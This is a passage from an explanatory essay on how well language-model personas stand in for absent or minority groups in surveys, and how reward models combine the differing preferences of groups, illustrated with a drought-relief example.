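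The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. An even split is usually easier to beat than the survey average, so a model could do fairly well on this benchmark and still fail Ratto's test. Larger models generally scored higher, which suggests that newer ones may have improved. Giving models more time to reason made no meaningful difference.

Scores fell when the models had to predict a particular group's answers instead of the whole population's. The size of the fall depended on the trait that defined the group.

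| Trait defining the group | Change in score |
|---|---|
| How religious people are | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Living in a town or the countryside | −3.2 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

Hu and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which groups disagreed, so the falls would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. In other respects their test was easier than representing an absent group. All the questions were in English, and they defined each group by a single trait because they had too few respondents to combine several. A developer interested in devout women in one rural region would need a much more specific prediction.

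The training that turns a language model into a chatbot explains part of the problem. Hu and colleagues found that it improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but made them worse where opinion was most divided. This training rewards a model for concentrating on a single highly rated answer, which suits someone who wants advice but represents disagreement poorly. When predicting conspiracy beliefs and manipulative attitudes, even the best models often did worse than guessing that people split evenly among the answers, probably because developers train chatbots away from such views. If a community holds opinions that AI companies discourage, a chatbot playing its members may sound more agreeable than they are.

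Comparisons with real individuals give similar results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of survey respondents. They compared the models with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among other real people with the same traits. On American social attitudes, no model beat the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. For example, when asked for a single answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the respondent's exact answer 24% of the time, compared with 39% for the table.

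Building a lookup table requires surveying a group's members, so nobody can build one for an absent group. The comparison therefore shows that models are a poor replacement for existing survey data, but not that they are worse than having no information.

Chen and colleagues also found that models' answers depend far too much on demographic traits. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* compares a model to a judge who applies a few cues from a profile with a consistency that real people lack. The simulated respondents are therefore unlikely to include a conservative who distrusts banks because one foreclosed on her home.

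A trait can look more decisive because a model exaggerates the differences between groups or because it makes the members of each group too similar. Suppose the variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 9, so group membership explains 10% of the total. If a model halves the variance between groups to 0.5 but cuts the variance within them to 0.5, membership explains 50%. The groups are closer together than in reality, yet membership seems to predict much more about each person. In Chen and colleagues' data, the gaps between groups also grew by a factor of two to four. A team looking for the group with the strongest opinion on an issue would have picked the wrong one at least half the time.

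Switching to a different model may only change which groups are misrepresented. On abortion, *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found DeepSeek-V3 more accurate for Democrats and liberals, but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 more accurate for Republicans and conservatives. In its Chinese data on attitudes to capitalism, only Qwen2.5 was notably accurate for people with low incomes or no college degree. Ratto likewise found that different models could misrepresent the same group differently on the same question. If a developer has no answers from the group, disagreement between models is a useful warning of error, but agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy because the models may share a stereotype.

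### Attempts at repair

Abels and colleagues tried to improve predictions by replacing demographic labels with people's own values. They took real respondents' answers to World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion and authority, and turned each answer into a short description. They told a model to answer other questions as a person who fitted those descriptions, then averaged over many personas to get a prediction for the country.

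They tested these value personas on ten populations. Nine lay at the edges of the World Values Survey's cultural map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, and the tenth was the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted average answers better than prompts that gave only a country or demographic traits. The largest gains were for populations that training text covers poorly, such as Ghana's.

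The personas' answers were still too alike. A simple remedy is to flatten the model's probabilities so that less likely answers become more common, but this also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues used a calibration that spreads the answers while keeping the average fixed:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) exp(βr_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for option k, r_k is the option's position on the scale, and q_k is the new probability. A larger T spreads the answers out, and β adjusts the probabilities to keep the average answer at its original value. The researchers chose T using real people's answers to other questions. Calibration brought the variety of the model's answers much closer to that of real people's, but it did not correct the average when the original was wrong.

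Both steps require survey answers, and the personas need them from the population itself. World Values Survey interviewers have spoken to Ghanaians, even though training text may cover Ghana poorly, but a developer who has never reached a group has no answers to turn into personas. The results are more encouraging for groups that a developer can reach in small numbers. Accuracy improved quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off, so even a small survey might provide much of the benefit. But predictions from small samples depended heavily on who was in them, so the developer would need to recruit carefully.

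Fine-tuning can correct a country's average without correcting how the model represents the groups within it. *Population Fidelity* by da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) shows how with a stylised example of three models that all reproduce a country's overall distribution of answers exactly. One gives every group the same answers, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third has differences of the right size but assigns them to the wrong groups. A developer who checked only the overall distribution would find no errors in any of them.

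The researchers then trained six models on answers from Mexico's World Values Survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, training moved the models' answers 0.038 closer to Mexico's average but lowered their score for representing groups within Mexico by 0.010. Across all the models and questions in the study, the typical score was about 0.83 for how closely a model matched each group's answers, but only 0.06 for how well it captured which groups resembled or differed from one another.

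Other attempts have gone better. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) reviews studies with positive, mixed and negative results. In one of them, fine-tuning on a survey about electric vehicles improved predictions for subgroups. Fine-tuning on survey answers is promising when a developer has many answers from a group and wants to estimate a few more on the same subject, but it helps little in guessing the values of people who haven't answered anything.

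### Where simulation works

Models are better at predicting the overall spread of opinion in a population than the opinions of its individual members. When Chen and colleagues asked models for percentages instead of single answers, their estimates came very close to the real distribution of American attitudes and fairly close to the distribution of values across 63 countries. Hu and colleagues found that models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse at predicting what people would choose in a gamble or a moral dilemma. Models are also more reliable when most people agree.

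Language models are mostly useful as stand-ins where pollsters already have good evidence. A developer might reasonably use a model to estimate how Americans would answer a slightly reworded version of a familiar question, because the model has probably seen many answers to similar questions. Success there doesn't justify assuming that the model can also predict how an uncontacted minority would want a chatbot to discuss death.

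### Would a perfect simulation include anyone?

Better models might eventually remove many of these errors, but *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing people with models would still defeat the purpose of including them.

A review of 16 proposals for using models in place of human participants, including three commercial products, found that 14 mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned cost, and six mentioned protecting people from harm. Eight said that simulation could make data more diverse, and one of these suggested simulating "vulnerable populations". Ten were broadly in favour of substitution and one was broadly against it.

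Agnew and colleagues discuss practical problems first. Models make things up, handle minority opinions badly and can't reproduce evidence such as facial expressions or reaction times. Their answers also reflect the attitudes of the period when they were trained, even after public opinion has changed. Agnew and colleagues accept that technical progress may solve these problems, so their main argument doesn't depend on current models being inaccurate.

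That argument rests on three values. Representation, in the sense Agnew and colleagues take from Pitkin, means acting in people's interests in a way that responds to them. Inclusion means sharing power. A participant can withhold information, leave, complain or tell a journalist that the project is unethical, and replacing participants with a model removes those powers or hands them to the developer. Understanding depends on researchers being able to imagine themselves in a participant's place. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien wandering into a laboratory and pressing buttons on a survey. The researcher would have a response but no good reason to think it expressed a preference, and they think a model's answers raise the same problem.

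The argument about understanding is the least convincing of the three if a developer uses a model only to make predictions. A model could predict a preference it doesn't have, just as a computer can usefully forecast rain without experiencing it. But a developer who never talks to members of the group loses the chance to learn that the question was a bad one.

The argument about power is stronger. If a model could predict perfectly how the Kenyan herders would choose between cash and animal feed, an aid agency would get the same answer from the model as from the herders. But at a meeting, the herders could also say that they wanted neither, ask why the agency had closed a well, or change their minds after hearing from one another. They could also refuse to deal with the agency at all. Predicting their choice, however accurately, gives them none of these opportunities.

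Defenders of substitution can point out that ordinary surveys also give participants little influence. Someone who moves a slider for £9 an hour can't set the agenda or veto the product, and Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise participation that gives people no real influence. Replacing an anonymous survey with an accurate model would therefore take less away from people than replacing a meeting where members could change the decision. But survey respondents can refuse to answer, and a low response rate may alert a company to distrust that a simulation would hide.

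### Is a rough guess better than no voice?

Some groups won't be consulted in any case, so supporters of simulation can argue that a rough guess at their views is better than leaving them out. *Generative AI voting* (2026) considers AI systems that directly represent people who abstain from voting, and argues that fair methods of collective choice can withstand the models' biases. On this view, simulated votes should be judged by whether including them produces a better decision than excluding those people.

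Ratto's results make this harder to defend. If nobody represents a group, decision-makers usually treat its members like everyone else, which in effect gives them the average answer. In Ratto's tests, that answer was more accurate than the models' guesses. A guess can still improve on the average when a group's position is distinctive and well documented. For instance, a model's guess that observant Jews would want a meal planner to avoid pork is almost certainly closer than the national average, but a developer could also look that up. For less familiar groups and questions, the developer can't tell whether the guess is an improvement without evidence from the group. And if people abstained on purpose, even an accurate simulated vote would override their refusal.

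The case for simulation is stronger where asking people would put them in danger. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that the practical problems with models don't defeat this argument, and that some researchers may consider the loss of accuracy worth accepting. But a model's answers would still be guesses, so testimony that an outsider can safely pass on would be better evidence.

The case for using a language model is strongest for testing questions before asking real people. *Random Silicon Sampling* recommends its method for preliminary testing and says that models can't entirely replace human respondents. A developer preparing to interview the herders could first try a draft questionnaire on several hundred personas for less than a dollar. The personas' answers might reveal an ambiguous question or suggest a disagreement that the questionnaire had overlooked. If the model was wrong, the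 herders' own answers could correct it.

This works only if the pilot doesn't narrow what the herders can say. If a developer deletes an answer because no persona chose it, she may remove one that herders would give. Pew's twins left at least one answer unchosen on nearly half the questions, including some answers that many real people gave. *Random Silicon Sampling* also found that its model leaned towards harmless responses on sensitive topics. The developer should therefore use the pilot to add questions and options, and leave space for answers that she didn't expect and the model didn't produce.

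## Checking whose picture of the group results

Comparing a stand-in's answers with a survey of the group shows how far the two differ, but not whose view the stand-in's answers express instead. A language model told to answer as a blind person may be wrong more or less at random, or it may repeat what sighted people imagine about blindness. A sighted developer will probably miss the second kind of error because the answers match what she already believes. To find it, she has to compare the stand-in's answers with those of outsiders as well as members.

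Researchers have looked for three faults in how models portray groups. Misportrayal means giving outsiders' view of a group in place of its members' own. Flattening means making members seem more alike than they are. Essentialism means treating a group's label as if it determined what its members think, as the books that Mohanty criticised did. Most of the tests for these faults would also work on a person standing in for the group.

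### Members, outsiders and models

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would.

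In July and August 2023, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They told each model to speak from the perspective of a person with a given identity living in America, and collected 100 answers to each question per identity. People and models wrote a few sentences instead of picking an option. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Others asked about political topics on which national survey data suggested that the groups differed most. In one annotation task, participants judged whether messages were toxic, and in another they rewrote gloomy messages in a positive way.

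The researchers deleted words that named the identity, then tested whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'. They used six measures of closeness, some based on shared words, some on a numerical summary of each answer's meaning, and some on a five-point rating of its content. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per identity on daily life and 48 on the two political questions. The table counts the comparisons in which a model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders'.

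| Persona | Daily life (out of 24) | Politics (out of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On politics, the models were also closer to outsiders more than half the time for Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48). When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", though the question had nothing to do with eyesight.

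The result for White people shows that misportrayal isn't confined to marginalised groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that it affects groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans rarely mention being White because they tend to treat it as the norm, while other people do mention it. Outsiders also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

On the annotation tasks, the researchers found no misportrayal, because identity made little difference to the answers of either people or models. They conclude that personas may be acceptable for labelling data when human labels would cost too much. But the toxicity task used only three messages and compared only racial groups, and the rewriting task compared only genders. We can therefore infer little from this result about cases like Mod-Guide's, where a Chakma expert recognised contempt in a post that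 GPT-4 had passed.

The counts suggest that models resemble outsiders more than members, but they are weaker evidence of how much more. All six measures use the same answers, so the 18 results out of 24 aren't independent. The difference between members' and outsiders' answers was often not statistically significant, and in those cases it matters little which group a model resembles. Models may also resemble outsiders because both were playing someone else, and anyone playing a blind person may talk too much about blindness. But persona prompting always involves playing someone else, so a developer who uses it would get the same result whatever the cause.

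### Why models might misportray and flatten

Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. When the phrase "a blind person" appears on a web page, a sighted person may well have written it, so a model learns to connect the label with what others say about blind people. A blind author's writing about cooking or taxes usually doesn't mention that the author is blind, so the model has no way to connect it with blindness.

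All four models also portrayed the groups as more uniform than they are on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings. Models playing non-binary people often generated complaints about others ignoring their pronouns. The non-binary participants described more varied experiences, and one wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

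The researchers attribute flattening to the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The loss falls when a model gives a high probability to the words that come next in the training text, and they argue that this favours the most likely answer over a range of answers.

This explanation is incomplete. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. If 70% of a group's members say yes to a question, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 99% has an average loss of 1.39. The loss is therefore lowest when a model matches the real spread of answers, at least where the text reveals who is speaking. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot is a more likely cause, as Hu and colleagues' results suggested. Wang and colleagues suspect this training made the two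 GPT models' answers especially flat. It doesn't explain everything either, because Wizard Vicuna's answers were also flatter than people's, even though its makers had removed moralising examples from its training data.

Wang and colleagues predict that newer models will have the same faults as long as developers train them the same way. One of the two proposed causes is doubtful, so newer models need their own tests.

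### Names, interviews and temperature

Names might work better than labels if labels lead a model to outsiders' descriptions, because authors sign their work with names. Wang and colleagues told the models to speak as people called Darnell Pierre or Ebony Washington instead of as "a Black man" or "a Black woman". The answers often moved closer to those of Black participants, but a gap remained, and the names didn't reliably help for Black men on Llama-2. Names made less difference for White men and women.

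Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine ways of writing a persona on five open models. Using names reduced stereotyped wording, as did presenting the persona's traits as answers in an interview. Personas of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people still produced the most stereotyped descriptions. Larger models weren't better. Llama-3.3-70B usually identified a group's most common answer, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 99.9%, which leaves almost no room for disagreement.

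Names also introduce errors. Given a surname common among Black Americans, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris. A name also doesn't reveal that someone is blind or non-binary, so this remedy can't be used for two of the groups that Wang and colleagues found misportrayed.

Raising the temperature did little to reduce flattening. At 1.4, where GPT-4 began to write nonsense, its answers were as varied as people's in their word sequences but less varied on the three other measures.

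A developer who only wants a wide range of reactions to a product may not need identity labels. Wang and colleagues compared personas based on race, gender, age or disability with others based on political leaning, personality type, star sign or a few random facts, such as owning a cat called George. Every model gave its widest range of answers without the demographic labels. The labels also produced stereotypes. When asked to comment on a friend's post, GPT-4 wrote "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man.

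### Changing the identity

A developer can also change only the identity in a prompt and see whether the answer changes. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and groups such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Naming the right group instead of a different one reduced the total error in the model's answers, compared with that group's real answers, by less than 2%. In a version trained to follow instructions, the reduction was 3.9%. On one question, younger and older adults differed by 11 points, and swapping the identity moved the model's answer by 1.7 points.

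Some of the model's internal components arranged the groups roughly according to how their real opinions differed, with a correlation of up to 0.63, but little of this information appeared in its answers. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question gave a more accurate estimate of a group's answer than anything Robbani obtained from the model. This result is consistent with Ratto's "When LLMs Speak for Groups".

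Other models have the opposite fault. In Chen and colleagues' data, demographic traits explained far more of the models' answers than of people's. A developer therefore can't easily interpret a change in a model's answer without knowing how large the change should be. Wu and Xiao (2026) illustrate this in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, using four recent models that ranked simulated patients by need. They changed details that vary with group membership, then compared the effect on each model's choices with the effect on a simple statistical model fitted to the same 80 examples. When the details predicted nothing, changing them should have had no effect, but it shifted DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices by 24 points. When the details were informative, changing them shifted its choices by a similar amount, 21 points, but this was close to the 23 that the evidence supported.

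The test also needs a control for irrelevant changes. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) added placebo details to prompts alongside demographic ones. The demographic details had more systematic effects, but some placebos changed the answers more.

If changing a persona's identity barely changes the model's answers, generating more personas won't help, and a thousand simulated herders may provide little more evidence than one. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found little difference between personas of different age, gender and student status. It points out that more answers from one model are repeated samples from one system, not additional independent respondents.

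### Several identities at once

Members of an absent population usually share several traits, such as a religion, a region and a low income. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) write in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* that a typical wave of Pew's national panel includes only about 30 Black Republicans, while a model could simulate a thousand for very little money. They tested eight models against every combination of up to three traits that had at least 20 real respondents in 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021.

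Their method uses a model's mistakes to work out which traits the model used. Suppose a model exaggerates how many Black Americans answer "not sure" and how many Republicans answer "agree". If it uses both race and party to simulate Black Republicans, it should exaggerate both answers. If it uses only party, it should exaggerate only "agree".

For personas with two traits, the errors for one trait alone explained the result better than the sum of both in 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Using the errors of their main model, GPT-4o-mini, the researchers calculated that this would happen by chance in about 40% of cases if a model combined the traits perfectly, and in about 84% if it ignored one trait completely. For two models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 79% and 78% on a smaller set of surveys. With three traits, the sum of all three best explained the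 result in at most 10% of cases, compared with about 67% expected from a model that combined them properly. Telling a model to integrate both traits, or to reason step by step, made no useful difference.

The models were also poor at choosing which trait to use. They tended to drop race and religion, the two that affected real opinions most, and to use gender, which mattered least. They were especially likely to drop race when the persona was Black, Hispanic or Asian, and to use it when the persona was White. In the two open models where the researchers could check, this tendency already existed before chatbot training. A developer who asks for devout women in a particular region may therefore get answers that reflect only their gender.

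Among real people, the differences associated with each trait roughly added up. For example, Black Republicans would differ from the national average by about the sum of the differences for Black Americans and for Republicans. Simulating two-trait groups with GPT-4o-mini left an error equivalent to 24% of respondents giving the wrong answer. Adding the real single-trait differences reduced this to 6%. A developer who has surveyed each trait separately should probably add the differences instead of asking a model. This finding also makes the additive estimate for rural minority-language speakers, discussed earlier, a more reasonable starting point. But it comes from Americans whom a national panel had reached, and a pattern that holds on average can fail in particular places, such as villages where religious leaders settle land disputes.

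Rennard and Xypolopoulos disagree with Wang and colleagues about flattening. In their data, the simulated members of a group disagreed with one another more than real members did, but the models shrank the differences between some groups. Wang and colleagues collected individual written replies, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos mainly asked each model how 1,000 hypothetical people would divide. Liu and colleagues had already found that such stated percentages are more spread out than a model's own answer probabilities. A developer therefore has to test for flattening in the answer format she plans to use.

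### The same person in different situations

A persona is usually a fixed profile, but people behave differently at work, at home and in front of officials. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, give the example of a city that tests a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident might ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. Testing on a persona described as distrusting the authorities would suggest that no version of the warning works.

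Harry and Feng prove that a fixed persona can't reproduce how a particular person reacts to a particular situation, beyond what is typical of similar people. The proof assumes that whoever wrote the persona knew nothing about those individual reactions, and that the situations people are in reveal nothing about those reactions either. The result isn't surprising under these assumptions, but it does mean that a larger model wouldn't solve the problem. The proof doesn't cover a persona built from records of how someone behaved in many settings.

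They also compared fixed personas with 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom had written three posts in different forums. After scoring the posts for personality traits, they found that stable differences between people explained about 1% of the variation. For fixed personas the figure was 91%, or 80% if the prompt mentioned the setting. The 1% is probably too low for people in general, because errors in scoring a short post count as changes within a person. But scoring errors alone probably don't explain so large a gap.

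Harry and Feng's alternative first selects the identity a situation brings out, such as parent or employee, and then has the model act on it. This reduced the share to 29%. Neither this method nor the fixed personas tracked individuals' reactions to any useful degree.

Their second experiment shows that a small change to the prompt can remove agreement with real people. They simulated a published survey that had asked 829 Black Americans about advertisements for a clinical trial and estimated six effects of trust in the healthcare system. The fixed personas matched the direction of five effects, but matched none after the researchers added one sentence naming the advertisement's theme. Guessing would match three on average. A developer who had tried only the first prompt would have been far too confident in the personas.

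The real answers used for checking also depend on context. A herder may tell an aid agency's interviewer something different from what she tells her neighbours, so a stand-in that matches her interview answers may not match what she says at home.

### Opinions that go together

A stand-in can get the total for every question right and still describe a group that doesn't exist. Suppose half of a community's members want to spend a grant on a well, the other half on a school, and nobody supports both. If a stand-in answers each question separately for each member, with 50% support for each project, about a quarter of its simulated members will support both projects and about a quarter will support neither.

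| Member's position | Real community | Stand-in answering independently |
|---|---|---|
| Supports both | 0% | 25% |
| Supports only the well | 50% | 25% |
| Supports only the school | 50% | 25% |
| Supports neither | 0% | 25% |

The 25% comes from multiplying the two halves (0.5 × 0.5), but nobody in the community actually wants both projects. An agency that relied on the stand-in might split the grant between the projects to please the quarter who seem to want both, and it would miss the community's main disagreement.

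Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models reproduce such patterns, using the World Values Survey and ten broad groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. They calculated how strongly the groups' average answers to each pair of questions rose and fell together, then compared this pattern with the one in the models' answers. Two random halves of the real survey produced almost identical patterns, with a correlation of 0.999. For a small model given persona prompts, the correlation with the survey's pattern was 0.158. Versions of the same model trained on Reddit posts from each group matched the totals for individual questions better, but their correlation was only 0.09. A developer who checked only the totals would have preferred the Reddit-trained versions, even though they reproduced the links between opinions less accurately.

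These were correlations between group averages, so the test would not detect the error in the well-and-school example. To detect it, the developer needs each member's answers to both questions. She can also give a simulated respondent its earlier answers, as Pew did with its digital twins, but she would still have to check whether the resulting combinations of answers occur among real members.

### Is some generalisation unavoidable?

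Supporters of simulation can reply that anyone who describes a group has to generalise. In *Position*, a paper on simulating societies, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider the argument that some flattening is acceptable because identity categories keep a simulation manageable. They object to models generalising without representing how age, race, class and experience of institutions jointly shape people's beliefs, but not to abstraction itself.

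The findings on combined traits support this complaint but also suggest that the task is easier than Li and colleagues imply. In the American surveys, adding up the effects of separate traits described small groups well, and better than the models did. Generalising from categories can therefore work if someone has measured the categories' effects.

Human stand-ins stereotype as well. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) reviews psychological research showing that people tend to see groups with less power as more uniform than dominant ones. The researchers had a 2023 version of ChatGPT write 52,000 short texts about American men and women of four ethnic groups. Its texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were 0.18 to 0.33 standard deviations more alike than those about White Americans. The difference between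 women and men was much smaller, at about 0.04. The model shared this human bias, so replacing it with a human outsider wouldn't remove it.

Wang and colleagues' experiment supports a similar point, since the models resembled human outsiders. But this is a reason to use a model only if the alternative is an outsider. When members of the group are available, they are the better comparison. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared models and people in Bangladesh on personas defined by religion, gender or politics. People's answers scored higher than the models' for every type of persona.

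A human stand-in's prejudices also affect fewer decisions than the biases of a model that many organisations use. A developer can dilute one person's prejudices by appointing others who disagree, but this is harder with a model because all its answers come from the same system.

Choosing a member doesn't remove the problem entirely. Lee and colleagues review research finding that members of less powerful groups also see their own group as more uniform than the dominant one. If a developer asks one Chakma woman what Chakma people think, she may understate how much they disagree. The developer should ask several members for their own views and measure the disagreement directly.

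### Choosing tests

Suppose a developer has built a model of the Kenyan herders and can interview 40 of them. She could put the same questions to the herders, the model and the aid agency's staff, asking the staff to answer as they imagine herders would. If the model's answers are closer to the staff's than to the herders', an agency that consulted the model would be consulting its own assumptions about herders. The same comparison can be used to check an aid worker who offers to stand in for the herders.

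Small samples limit what she can detect. If 28 of the 40 herders (70%) prefer animal feed to cash, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, even if she chose them at random. That is enough to reject a stand-in whose figure is 97%, but not one whose figure is 60%. Even a perfect stand-in would show some error against a sample this small, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend splitting the real respondents into random halves and measuring how much the halves differ. Before they allowed for this noise, rare combinations such as Republican atheists seemed the hardest to simulate, but afterwards these combinations were no harder than common ones.

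Some tests need no answers from the group, and these are the only tests anyone can run for future generations. They can show that a stand-in is bad but not that it is good, because a model could respond sensibly to every change in the prompt and still misrepresent the herders.

| Test | What it detects | Does it need data from the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the stand-in with members and with outsiders imitating them | Misportrayal | Yes, members' own answers |
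| Compare how varied the answers are | Flattening or exaggerated disagreement | Yes, answers from many members |
| Compare the stand-in with the average of other groups' answers | Whether using the label improves accuracy | Yes |
| Cross-tabulate answers to different questions | Combinations of opinions that members don't hold | Yes, the same members' answers to several questions |
| Replace the identity, with an irrelevant detail as a control | Whether the label affects the answer | Only to judge how large the effect should be |
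| Add a second and third trait | Traits that the stand-in ignores | Only to judge whether the answer changes correctly |
| Change the situation but not the person | Personas that behave the same everywhere | Only to judge how much members themselves change |
| Reword the prompt, or replace the label with a name | Answers that depend on incidental wording | No |

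## Combining the values and letting the group object

Once a developer has a group's values, whether its members stated them or someone guessed them, the developer still has to combine them with everyone else's. A small mistake about the group or the choice of combining rule can change what the finished system does. Often only the group's members would notice, so they need an effective way to object.

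### How a single reward model counts votes

In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, a minority narrowed the gap between two answers without changing which one scored higher. With three or more answers, the results are less intuitive. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people with different values train one reward model, it ranks the options by Borda count. Under this voting rule, an option earns one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. With three options, the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

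This follows because, when the scores best fit the training data, the model predicts as many wins for each option as that option actually had. So if raters compare every pair equally often, an option that won more comparisons overall must get a higher score. A person who ranks an option first among three would choose it in two comparisons, which is why it gets two points.

Suppose a developer is training a model to advise on drought relief in a district with 60 townspeople and 40 herders. The model can recommend cash, animal feed or trucked water. The townspeople rank cash first, feed second and water last. The herders rank feed first, water second and cash last, because their nearest market is several days' walk away.

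| Ranking recorded for the herders | Cash | Feed | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, water, cash (their real ranking) | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| Feed, cash, water (a stand-in's guess) | 160 | 140 | 0 |
| None, because the herders are absent | 120 | 60 | 0 |

When the herders rank the options themselves, feed wins by 140 points to 120, although 60 of the 100 people prefer cash to feed. The best-fitting scores put feed about 0.3 above cash, which implies that people would choose feed over cash 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time.

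A stand-in from the town might know that herders want feed most, but wrongly assume that they prefer cash to water. He would get two of the three comparisons right, but his one mistake would make cash win by 160 to 140, the same outcome as if nobody had represented the herders. A developer who tested him only on first choices would miss this mistake.

Borda count also rewards tactical answers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the townspeople pretended to like feed least, cash would win with 120 points, against 100 for water and 80 for feed. The developer's choice of options can also change the winner. If the model had never offered water, cash would have beaten feed by 60 to 40.

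The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any option any score. Real datasets compare some answers far more often than others. If raters rarely saw water, the result would be close to a straight vote between cash and feed, and cash would win. The theorem shows what pooling can do, but it doesn't predict the exact ranking in a commercial model.

Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money. Averaging the strength of people's preferences would favour mentioning the grant, but it could also let a few people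 with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. They also prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal that average.

The paper's remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. The researchers tested it on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores for the two sets separately, but only 53% for the combined data. A developer could therefore detect the conflict without knowing which raters had followed which instruction. The developer can also choose answers by the low end of their score ranges, which penalises answers that some raters strongly dislike. But the experiment combined data from two instructions rather than two communities, and no method of this kind can detect disagreement from a group that supplied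 no comparisons.

### Keeping the groups apart

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can train a reward model for each group. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a model on everybody's comparisons, which mostly teaches it the majority's preferences, and then trains a copy further on a minority's comparisons. This method needs group labels and enough comparisons from the minority to train the copy.

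The developer then needs a rule for choosing between the groups' scores. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the system to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. If we treat the points in the drought example as satisfaction, cash leaves the herders with none and water leaves the townspeople with none. Feed gives everybody at least one point, so the rule picks feed. With the stand-in's mistaken ranking, cash and feed tie. Separate models keep the majority's preferences from outweighing the minority's, but they don't correct a wrong guess about what the minority wants.

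Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the worst-off group is also a minority, which is the case it most needs to handle. Their alternative learns traits that the groups' judgements have in common, and improved the win rate by up to 20%. Like the survey models that fill empty cells, it uses other people's answers to make up for the minority's small number of answers.

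Developers can also choose a jury, as in "Jury Learning" (2022) by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues. The developer decides who should judge online comments, for example by reserving half the seats for women, and a model predicts how individual raters with those traits would vote. When practitioners designed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The method makes the developer's choice of whom to count explicit, so others can criticise it. But the jurors are simulations of people who rated other comments, so developers can't include jurors from a group that rated nothing. A jury that decides by majority can also outvote its minority members every time.

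### Showing disagreement instead of settling it

*Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to build models that represent many values at once. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with aligning models to a "Silicon Valley default". Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions in 2024, and each would handle the drought question differently.

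An Overton model would set out the case for cash, feed and water and explain who favours each. This suits an official who is still deciding, although somebody has to judge which views are reasonable enough to include. A steerable model would answer from the herders' point of view when asked, which requires accurate information about that view. Persona prompting is one way to steer a model, but it has all the faults described earlier. A distributional model would recommend each option as often as people choose it, so a herder who asked once would have a 60% chance of being given the townspeople's preferred option. None of the three models determines what the aid agency should buy.

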